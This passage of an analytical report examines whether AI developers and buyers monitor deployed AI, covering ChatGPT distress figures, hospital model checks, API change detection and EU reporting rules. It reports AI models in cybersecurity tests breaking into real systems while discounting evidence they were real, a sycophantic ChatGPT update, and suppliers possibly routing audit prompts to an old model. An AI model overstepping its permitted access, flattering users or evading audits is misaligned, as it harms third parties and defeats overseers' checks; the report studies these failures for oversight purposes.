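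Because these are the first such figures, they cannot show whether the March or April updates made more people unwell. OpenAI would need comparable figures from before the updates, which it could still produce by applying its current method to any older conversations it has kept.

OpenAI has so many users to sample that false alarms are a bigger obstacle to measuring a rare condition than sample size. If its method identified distress perfectly, two samples of about 112,000 users each would usually be enough to detect a rise from 0.07% to 0.105%. But suppose 700 people in a sample of a million show real signs of psychosis or mania, and the method catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag about 1,560 people, only 560 of them correctly. If an update changes how people write and the false-alarm rate rises to 0.15%, the number flagged will rise by nearly a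 third even though nobody's health has changed.

OpenAI acknowledges false alarms and warns that future figures may not be comparable with current ones. The chatbot's answers are also hard to judge, since OpenAI's clinical experts agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Still, OpenAI reported large improvements after an update to GPT-5. The share of answers that met its standards rose from 50% to 97% on a deliberately difficult set of conversations about emotional reliance, and from 27% to 92% on another such set about severe mental health symptoms. Six months after the sycophantic update, OpenAI also added emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model.

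OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described a way to carry brief notes about serious warning signs from one conversation to another. It reported that safe responses in long, difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. It gave no new estimate of how many users showed signs of distress, so readers can't tell whether fewer people are in trouble.

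Deliberate avoidance is harder to rule out here than in the other cases. OpenAI measured use by the hour but did not measure distress for years, even though some of its staff had worried about vulnerable users since 2020. Evidence of distress could also help people sue the company. This fits the earlier prediction that companies will monitor least where users cannot trace the harm. But the same gap would appear if OpenAI had built its measurements around growth and the harms it was legally required to look for. No published message or witness account shows anyone refusing to measure distress for fear of the result. OpenAI also worked with outside researchers on its first study and published its estimates while facing a wrongful-death lawsuit. A company determined not to know would probably have avoided doing so.

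OpenAI still faced commercial pressure after it had the figures. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### The cases that never become public

All these episodes come from companies that admitted a problem, usually after customers had complained in public. Suppose AI companies make 100 harmful changes, half of them obvious to users and half not. If companies find and publish 40% of the obvious changes and 4% of the others, outsiders will read about 20 obvious changes and two less obvious ones. They might conclude that users notice almost every harmful change, even though half were not obvious to users.

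Companies that publish detailed accounts may be the ones least inclined to avoid bad news, and no company is likely to report that it avoided bad news. In its report on the sycophantic update, OpenAI mentioned that trial users liked the update, but reporters learned about the daily return rates from employees.

Another leak shows that a developer may know more about how its product affects people than it has published, although companies keep much of their research private for ordinary reasons. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a November 2026 Times report on a document that an employee gave to the newspaper. According to the document, about 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, and nearly half of those concern relationships or other interpersonal problems. OpenAI's researchers had looked into the chatbot's relationship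 advice and warned that it could inflame emotions.

A company can reduce this selection problem by searching all its records, including those that nobody has complained about. Anthropic did something similar in 2026, though for safety tests rather than products in use. In these tests, AI models tried to break into simulated computer systems, and some reached real ones instead.

The first known case involved OpenAI's models, which broke into parts of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. About a week later, on 19 July, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems. It linked the activity to the break-in the next day and disclosed it on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) suggests that OpenAI could have acted earlier.

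The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July, it began reviewing 141,006 test runs. By the next day, it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

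Anthropic had held the evidence for about three months but needed only roughly a day to find it, so difficulty is a poor explanation for the delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test records until then. There is also no evidence that Anthropic avoided looking. It started the search without any complaint from the victims and published what it found within a week. It seems not to have considered a full search worthwhile until a competitor's disclosure suggested there might be something to find.

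Anthropic's first account of the incidents was too favourable. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures than model failures, and said the models had apparently believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. After more analysis, it reported in September that the models had discounted strong evidence that the systems were real, and that it had relied too heavily on their stated beliefs.

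The first search had also missed an incident from January. Anthropic discovered it in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation it had asked to investigate. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from outside its cybersecurity tests, and found no other case as serious.

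## Do organisations that buy AI check it once it is in use?

An organisation that buys AI cannot search the supplier's servers the way Anthropic searched its own when users complained. But it often has evidence that the supplier lacks, such as which patients fell ill after a program rated them low-risk. Few industries have recorded how often buyers use such evidence.

The broadest account of current practice comes from NIST, the US standards agency. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in spring 2025 with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Rao and colleagues combined what they heard with a review of 87 papers and published the results in March 2026. They count any measurement of a system in use as monitoring.

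Participants described weak incentives to monitor deployed AI. One said that customers who do not see the value of monitoring have no incentive to pay extra for it. Others saw no incentive to report incidents, and pointed out that some organisations benefit from withholding information that would help society but make them look bad. Participants also raised practical obstacles, saying that research on how people use a system can wait months for internal approval and that some employers don't know which AI tools their staff use on personal accounts.

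These are the anonymous opinions of people interested enough in monitoring to attend a workshop. Rao and colleagues did not measure how many organisations fail to monitor, or how many of those prefer not to know what monitoring would reveal.

### How many hospitals check

American hospitals are the best-documented buyers, because the American Hospital Association regularly surveys them about their technology. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to the 2023 survey. About 65% used predictive models, which estimate such things as a patient's risk of getting worse or missing an appointment (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*). Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had evaluated the models for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients than for others.

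*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports the next year's results, the first to cover monitoring of AI after its introduction.

| Check on the hospital's own data, 2024 | All or most models | Some or few models | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction | 58% | 20% | 18% |

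For any given check, only about 3–5% of hospitals said they did not do it at all. Far more did not know whether they did it, even though the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. Someone else may have been doing the monitoring, since 74% of hospitals said several people or committees were accountable for evaluating models. But if that person has never heard of the results, the results may not be reaching anyone who can switch a model off.

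The true rate of useful monitoring is probably lower than 58%, because hospitals reported on themselves, only about half of those invited replied, and a single review shortly after launch would count as much as a weekly test. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same survey and found that 47% of hospitals with predictive models did all three checks for most or all of their models, while 33% did none of the three for even most of them.

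Generative AI has since spread faster than hospitals had planned. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. Its most common use was writing up notes from recorded consultations. The study gives no figures for checking, so the latest national figures on checking are for predictive AI, an older kind. Hospitals may check generative AI less. Those that built their own predictive models were more likely to test them locally, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, but only 29% of hospitals with generative AI had developed any of it themselves.

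### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prompt treatment saves lives. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, offered a model that repeatedly recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis from the hospital's records, and hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic reported that the model had an AUC, a common measure of accuracy, of 0.76 to 0.83. This means that if you picked one patient with sepsis and one without at random, the model would give the patient with sepsis the higher score 76% to 83% of the time. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

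In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published their own test of Epic's sepsis model, using 38,455 stays at the university's hospital in 2018 and 2019. They measured an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight of them to find one case. The model flagged a patient whom doctors had failed to treat promptly with antibiotics in only 7% of the stays with sepsis. Alerts were most useful in these cases.

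Epic disputed the findings. It said that the researchers had not adjusted the model to the hospital, as customers should before using it, and it pointed to better results elsewhere. Part of the disagreement may come from when the score is taken. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture, the order enters the patient's record and can raise the model's score. In 2024, another Michigan team, led by Fahad Kamran and Jenna Wiens, found an AUC of 0.87 using scores from the patient's whole stay, 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis, and 0.53 using only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. A supplier could therefore honestly quote 0.87 to a hospital that needed to know how well the model works before a doctor orders a culture.

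In 2022, Epic released a revised sepsis model. The company changed the definition of sepsis, made the score depend less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. In 2024, it published free software that hospitals can use to test AI models on their own data. These were improvements, but they left much of the checking to hospitals.

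The 2021 study found that the sepsis model had never worked as well in Michigan as its supplier's figures suggested. The model also drifted when COVID-19 reached the United States in spring 2020. Daily sepsis alerts across 24 hospitals rose by more than 40%, although the hospitals had about a third fewer patients. Michigan's hospital turned its alerts off that April. Staff could hardly miss so many false alarms. If the new disease had instead caused the model to issue fewer alerts, staff would have been interrupted less and might well have been pleased.

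### Does cost explain the gap?

Hospitals with more money and staff check their AI more. In the 2024 survey, 62% of hospitals in a larger group monitored all or most of their models after introducing them, compared with 38% of independent hospitals. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong and colleagues suggested several reasons for not evaluating models, including cost, a lack of technical skill, no financial incentive and a belief that nobody requires it.

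Monitoring a medical model can also be harder than testing it before launch, because a useful model changes the outcomes the hospital checks it against. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 30 would develop sepsis without treatment. If the alerts lead doctors to treat them early and prevent ten cases, the records show only 20 correct alerts, and the model seems to have got worse because its alerts helped patients. To correct for this, the hospital needs a statistician, or a period in which it records the scores without showing them to doctors.

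The share of hospitals that checked for accuracy was 19 percentage points higher than the share that checked for bias in 2023, and 14 points higher in 2024. Cost is a weaker explanation for this gap, because a hospital that has tested accuracy already has the scores and outcomes, and can often begin a bias check by splitting them by sex, age or race. A hospital might prefer not to have a document showing that its model works badly for Black patients, which would lead to a gap like this.

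But the bias check is often less informative. Among 10,000 patients, perhaps 700 have sepsis, and a group making up 5% of patients would have about 35 of the cases. If the model catches a third of all cases, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points for the whole hospital and 16 points for the small group. Hospitals may also disagree about which groups to compare or how large a difference matters. The survey had no question about reasons, so its results don't show whether hospitals that skip the bias check do so because of these difficulties or because they would rather not know.

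Other patterns in the survey do not look like avoidance. Hospitals test the models they built more than those they bought, the opposite of what would be expected if people were mainly protecting their own work. They probably do so because building a model takes the same staff and data as testing one. For-profit hospitals were the most likely to report monitoring, at 81%, compared with 56% of non-profit hospitals. The 81% figure may reflect the policies of a few large chains that each own many hospitals.

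The most direct test would offer a random selection of hospitals a free, confidential evaluation of their models. Nobody has run it yet. If money and skill are the obstacles, most hospitals should accept. Researchers could then offer other hospitals the same evaluation on condition that the results become public, and see how many more refuse.

### How a customer can detect a changed model

The cost of checking is easier to estimate when a customer only wants to know whether its supplier has changed the model. The customer sends a fixed set of prompts soon after approving the system, then sends the same prompts later and compares the two sets of answers. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so one different answer proves little, and the customer has to compare how often each kind of answer appears.

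A well-known early comparison of model versions shows why the choice of prompts matters. In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in the March version to 2.4% in the June version. However, every number in the test was prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the older version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the newer one nearly always that it was not, so neither was doing much to work out the answer. When Chen and colleagues later included numbers that were not prime, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The model's behaviour had changed, but the first test greatly exaggerated how much worse it had become. The versions were also openly labelled, so the researchers did not have to discover that the model had changed.

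Newer methods look for unannounced changes. *You've Changed* (2025) describes one that collects large samples of text from the same prompts at different times and compares them with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test takes some measurable feature of the text, which might be sentence length, and finds the largest gap between the two samples:

$$D = \max_x |F_1(x) - F_2(x)|$$

Here $F_1(x)$ is the share of the first sample with a value of $x$ or less, and $F_2(x)$ is the same share for the second. If 40% of sentences used to have ten words or fewer and 65% now do, $D$ is at least 0.25. Chance is less likely to produce such a gap in larger samples.

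Collecting long answers is expensive, so other methods use very short ones. Before writing each word or part of a word, called a token, a language model gives every possible token a probability. Some suppliers reveal the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. The method behind the 14-cents-a-year estimate mentioned earlier sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records these probabilities as logarithms. It repeats this many times and calculates

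$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the earlier and later periods, and $n$ is the number of different tokens seen. To judge whether $S$ is unusually large, the method shuffles the two periods together at random many times and counts how often chance produces a value as high. In tests on slightly altered models, Chauvin and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.915 for telling changed models from unchanged ones. Asking 100 algebra questions every hour gave an AUC of 0.878 and would have cost $332 a year.

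But only 23% of the services available to them through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, supplied these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. The model is set to choose its most likely token every time, so most prompts produce the same first token whenever they are repeated. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny variations in the supplier's computers determine which one the model chooses. Even a small change to the model's weights tends to break the tie, so one of the two tokens stops appearing.

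A customer can find such prompts by trying many short ones three times each and keeping those that give more than one answer. It then records 50 answers to each of five prompts, and later collects three new answers to each. The measure of change for a prompt is

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of answers that were token $i$ before and after. If two answers each appeared half the time and only one of them appears now, $TV$ is 0.5. With just three new answers, this happens by chance for one unchanged prompt about a quarter of the time. It should happen for all five together only about once in a thousand checks ($0.25^5 \approx 0.001$).

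In laboratory tests, this method had an AUC of 0.9, and hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The best existing method that used only a model's answers had an AUC of 0.88 and would cost $67 a year. The tests used small models, with at most nine billion weights, and the method does not suit every service. About 78% of the 131 commercial services that the researchers tried had at least one suitable prompt.

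Both methods also found apparent changes in commercial services. The first tracked 189 services over more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, or a little under one per service per year. When the researchers asked four suppliers about some of these, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The second tracked 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public log confirmed one of these, in which the supplier had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one.

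Responding to alarms is the expensive part of checking. A company that checks every hour runs 8,760 tests a year, so a false-alarm rate of just 1% would produce about 88 false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues avoided most of these by flagging only very large or lasting shifts, but this misses some small or brief shifts. After a true alarm, the company still has to run a quality test, such as the 1,770-case test described at the start, to learn whether the answers are worse.

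Even so, a cheap alarm can save a lot of work. If a supplier changes its model about once a year, a company that retests only after an alarm needs perhaps one or two thorough tests a year instead of twelve monthly ones. It would still have to check separately for drift, which these methods cannot detect because the model itself stays the same.

A supplier that wanted to hide a change could try to recognise test prompts and send them to the old model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids easily recognised patterns of requests. The method compares the supplier's answers with those of a genuine copy of the model running on the customer's own computers, so it works only for models that customers can download.

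Many companies may never have heard of the methods behind these alarms, which are new and come from academic research. Others may see no point in an alarm they could not act on. Price cannot explain why a company that already spends thousands of dollars a month on a model doesn't have one.

### When the findings would be useless

Suppose a support centre discovers that its AI gives worse answers since the supplier's latest update, which will cost the centre $40,000 a year. Switching suppliers would cost $300,000, because the centre would have to rewrite its prompts, rebuild its software and retrain its staff. If the supplier will not restore the old model or pay compensation, the centre will stay with it anyway. Even a cheap test for the decline would be a waste of money, because the result would not change what the centre does.

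Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, build a mathematical model of this situation and follow its effects back to the supplier. The supplier first chooses how easy its product is to audit, $t$, and how much effort to put into preventing harm, $e$. Customers buy only if $t$ reaches a minimum level, such as a set of documents that their purchasing departments require. The customer then chooses how much to monitor, $m$. Harm occurs with probability $\theta - e$, where $\theta$ is the risk if the supplier does nothing. The chance of usable evidence of the harm is

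$$p = 1 - \exp(-\alpha t - \beta m)$$

so it rises with both auditability and monitoring, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strongly. Evidence lets a regulator penalise the supplier and lets the customer recover some of its loss. The recoverable share is $\delta/(1+s)$, where $s$ is the switching cost. When $s$ is 1, the customer can recover half as much as it could if switching were free, and when $s$ is 9, only a tenth, because a supplier has little reason to compensate a customer that cannot leave.

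The customer monitors up to the point where a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

$$k_m m = \kappa(\theta - e)\,\frac{\delta}{1+s}\,\beta\exp(-\alpha t - \beta m)$$

The left side is the cost of slightly more monitoring. The right side is the customer's loss from a harm, $\kappa$, multiplied by the probability of harm, the share of that loss the customer can recover and the extra chance of finding evidence. A higher switching cost reduces the right side, so the customer monitors less.

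The supplier, which can predict this, chooses

$$e = \frac{\lambda F}{k_e}\left[1 - \frac{\exp(-\alpha t - \beta m)}{1 + \beta m} + \Delta\right]$$

up to a maximum of $\theta$, where no risk is left. It puts in more effort when penalties, $\lambda F$, are high and prevention, $k_e$, is cheap. The terms in brackets measure how exposed the supplier is to those penalties. Monitoring by the customer increases this exposure, and so does $\Delta$, the strength of any independent audit. (The $1 + \beta m$ is there because a safer product also leads the customer to monitor less, which gives the supplier a further reason to make it safer.) The supplier gains nothing by making its product easier to audit than customers demand, so it meets the minimum and stops. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance when the paperwork is in order but the supplier prevents less harm than would be best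 for society.

In the worked example, $\theta$ is 0.6, the minimum $t$ is 0.2 and every other constant is 1. The best outcome for society would be no harm.

| Setting | Switching cost, $s$ | Independent audit, $\Delta$ | Monitoring, $m$ | Prevention, $e$ | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High switching cost, no audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
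| Easier switching and an audit | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Easier switching more than triples monitoring and cuts expected harm by about a quarter. Even if switching were free, the equations would still give expected harm of about 0.21, because the customer would still weigh the cost of monitoring only against its own loss.

The last row makes the combination look more important than it is. With these numbers, an audit strength of about 0.42 is enough to eliminate harm whatever the switching cost, so the audit would have eliminated it even for customers who could not leave. The example also assumes that the audit is free. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that an audit the supplier controls would add little to $\Delta$.

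Monitoring drops to zero in that row because there is no harm left to find, but stopping would be risky for a real customer. In the model, the supplier chooses its level of prevention once, before the customer starts monitoring, and never updates the product. A real customer that stopped monitoring because its supplier had behaved well last year would miss whatever the supplier changed this year. Monitoring in the model also cannot prevent harm directly, whereas a hospital that notices many false alerts can switch them off without waiting for the supplier.

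This is theory, with constants chosen to illustrate the mechanism, so 0.37 is not an estimate for any real market. The hospital surveys offer only a rough test, and their results do not obviously support the theory. Replacing a hospital's record system is extremely expensive, and many hospitals get their AI from the system's supplier. Yet 63% of hospitals using the market leader's record system monitored all or most of their models, compared with 49% of other hospitals. The market leader's customers may have more money or better tools, and hospitals with other systems can be just as tied to theirs. A better test would follow the same organisations before and after switching became easier, and Burnat and Davidson suggest studying customers as they move between suppliers.

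Burnat and Davidson's customer also has a different reason for not checking than the company in the earlier model. That company refused even a free test because finding the fault would cost it $5 million. Burnat and Davidson's customer has nothing to fear from what it finds, and would accept a free result if there were any chance of using it to recover money. Easier switching would help that customer, but it would do less for a hospital that fears claims from patients whose sepsis its model missed, because the hospital would still face those claims after changing supplier.

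## Which rules would make it pay to look?

A company that fears its own findings needs remedies other than easier switching. In the earlier model, it looks only if

$$\frac{c}{q} + F + K < s(L + N)$$

A rule can lower the cost of looking, for instance by reducing the cost of knowing ($K$). It can also raise the cost of not looking, by raising the penalty for not having looked ($N$), the chance that someone traces the harm ($s$) or the payment that results if they do ($L$).

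Whether the company wants the test to work depends on another comparison. Each change that a test finds costs it the repair, $F$, plus $K$, and each one it misses costs $sL$ on average, so a more accurate test is worth having only if

$$F + K < sL$$

The penalty $N$ drops out, because any test is enough to avoid it.

### Duties to monitor

Earlier, a penalty of 15 million had little effect on harm that was hard to trace, because the company paid only after someone had traced it. A legal duty to monitor can remove that condition, since an inspector can ask for test records before anything has gone wrong. If the chance of an inspection in each period is $a$ and the chance of a harmful change is $q$, the right side of the inequality becomes

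$$sL + \frac{aN}{q}$$

With $s = 0.1$ and one inspection every 20 periods, a 15-million fine raises the right side to $2 + 7.5 = 9.5$ million, just above the 9 million that looking costs.

But a test that catches 15% of harmful changes costs the company only $2 + 0.15 \times 7 + 0.85 \times 2 = 4.75$ million, and it also produces records to show the inspector. The duty achieves little unless inspectors can recognise a weak test, which JPMorgan's own model reviewers failed to do.

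The European Union's AI Act explicitly requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and medical devices, to monitor them after release. Providers are the companies that put a system on the market under their own name. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 72* requires them to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on a system's performance throughout its life, and to use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. On a plain reading, a provider that did no monitoring would be in breach even if its system had harmed nobody.

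Providers must also report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets a limit of 15 days, shortened to ten after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Each period starts on the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If a provider isn't looking for incidents, the period may never start, and the provider can then be held in breach only of Article 72.

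Article 73 also requires providers to investigate, and to tell the authorities before changing a system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. Otherwise, a company could destroy the evidence of what went wrong by restoring an earlier version of its model.

### What is in force in December 2026

Neither article has much practical effect yet. Both have formally applied since 2 August 2026, because they are not among the postponed parts listed in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. In slides reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission explained that under its proposal, no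 system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, so the related duties bind nobody before then. The final law has the same structure.

The Omnibus also dropped a planned binding template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. A voluntary template lets companies fit monitoring to their product, but also gives them more room to choose a weak test.

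Systems already on the market when the rules take effect will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Drift in an unchanged system does not end the exemption, but an update might. A provider that concludes its update was significant takes on all the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The exemption therefore gives providers a new reason to avoid finding out how much an update changed a system, and to describe their updates as minor.

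Once the rules apply, fines can be large. The Omnibus lets the Commission's AI Office fine a company for breaching any provision that applies to systems it builds on its own general-purpose model. The usual maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities will supervise most other systems, but as of July, most countries were expected to miss the August deadline for setting these authorities up, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). If inspections came only once in 100 periods, the right side of the example would fall to 3.5 million, and the company would not run even the weak test.

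Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track, document and report serious incidents. They have until August 2027 to comply for models released before the duty began. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025 and Meta refused to sign.

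The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes monitoring after release. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must watch media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report problems. They must report an incident to the authorities within two to 15 days, send updates every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that companies need processes for tracking information before an incident happens, so a signatory that did not try to look would break its commitments.

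The code deals mainly with extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. It does not cover a shop's chatbot that starts quoting the wrong prices.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is similarly narrow. Developers of the most powerful models must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law imposes no general duty to monitor for behaviour changes, but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, so one that promised monitoring and didn't do it could be in breach. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and a cautious company can avoid that risk by promising less. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers, which helps when somebody knows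 about a problem the company hasn't disclosed.

### Reporting duties and late reports

Medical device makers in the United States have long had a reporting duty that starts when they learn of a problem. They generally have 30 days from then to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could.

In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) checked how often companies met the deadline, using more than 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late* puts the late share at 13.6%, or about 600,000 reports. Most of the late reports took more than 180 days to arrive, and these made up 9.1% of all reports, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion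 of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025).

About five in six medical device adverse event reports with usable dates arrived on time. Some headlines put the late share at nearly a third, but that figure includes reports with missing or invalid dates (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports (TechTarget, *Medical device report delays raise safety concerns*). Since most companies usually met the deadline, the long delays probably had more to do with particular companies or products than with a general difficulty in filing reports.

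These figures cover only problems that manufacturers eventually reported. They leave out injuries that a company never learned of, so they understate the true delay between harm and report. An editorial quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) argues for active surveillance that uses data from patients' routine contact with health services.

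Harsher penalties for late reports could make matters worse by encouraging companies to report everything. In the economist Előd Takáts's model of banks that report suspected money laundering, very high fines for missing a case lead banks to flag so many transactions that investigators can no longer tell which ones matter. AI companies could similarly send regulators every dip in a test score. Regulators would be better off with fewer reports, each stating how large the change was and how much testing supports it.

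### Safe harbours

A safe harbour lowers $K$ by reducing penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own problems. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered one since 1995. If a company finds a violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly, the EPA waives the punitive part of the fine. The company still repays whatever it saved by breaking the rule. The offer excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

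By October 1999, about 670 organisations had used the policy to report possible violations at more than 2,700 sites. The EPA considered the policy a success, but Pfaff and Sanchirico questioned this in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004). They compared the self-reported violations with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement, and concluded that the self-reported ones were typically relatively minor. Companies more often confessed to reporting failures, such as not filing a form, than to illegal emissions. In one of the largest cases, the telephone company GTE disclosed about 600 violations at 314 sites. Many of these violations were failures to tell emergency planners about the acid in its batteries.

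Companies may have hidden their serious violations, or the ones willing to audit themselves may have had few to find. The exclusion for serious harm also discourages companies from reporting serious violations, and the policy does not protect companies from lawsuits by people they have injured.

*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that sites were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them, so the safe harbour seems to have worked best where companies had reason to fear discovery. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that sites which disclosed violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also inspected those sites less, and the improvement suggests that they were generally right to do so. However, companies that were already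 improving may have been the most likely to report, which would exaggerate the policy's apparent effect.

Another of their studies, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), found that companies were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators watched them closely, and less likely when they had poor records. A safe harbour for AI might therefore attract mainly careful companies with small problems to report.

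The EPA's terms would also be difficult to copy because they exclude violations that a company finds through monitoring the law already requires. If AI companies had a legal duty to monitor, the same exclusion would deny them protection for the faults that the duty was meant to reveal. An AI safe harbour would have to cover those faults, perhaps with a larger discount for tests that go beyond the legal minimum. Under the AI Act, authorities setting a fine must consider whether the company reported its own breach, but this is a weaker incentive because the company cannot know the discount in advance.

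### Confidential reporting in aviation

Pilot reporting shows how a safe harbour can protect individuals. In December 1974, a Trans World Airlines (TWA) flight hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after misunderstanding similar instructions. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

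The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, soon set up a reporting programme. It realised that pilots would hesitate to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names before sharing them. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the case involves a crime or an accident. The programme has received more than two million reports.

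The number shows that people will report mistakes when it is safe to do so, but it doesn't show how many accidents the programme has prevented. It also can't show how common a problem is, because pilots choose what to report. The same approach could help an AI engineer whose manager would lose a bonus over a bad test result. An outside body could take the engineer's warning and pass it to other companies using the same model, without revealing who sent it.

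Protection for companies is easier to abuse. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA, under a separate programme for airlines, that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for cracks in the fuselage. It then flew the uninspected aircraft another 1,451 times. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure even though the flights continued. Inspections later found cracks in six of the aircraft, and Southwest agreed to pay $7.5 million. A safe harbour for AI should therefore protect a company only once it has stopped the harm, and someone outside the company should confirm that it has.

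### Letting other people look

Outside audits, researcher access, user reports and government monitoring all raise $s$, the chance that somebody traces the harm. They can also lower the cost to the company of knowing about a fault, because an outsider would probably reveal it anyway. In the example of harm that is hard to trace, raising $s$ from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the average cost of missing a change from 2 million to 10 million. Finding and repairing a change costs 7 million, so the company now wants an accurate test.

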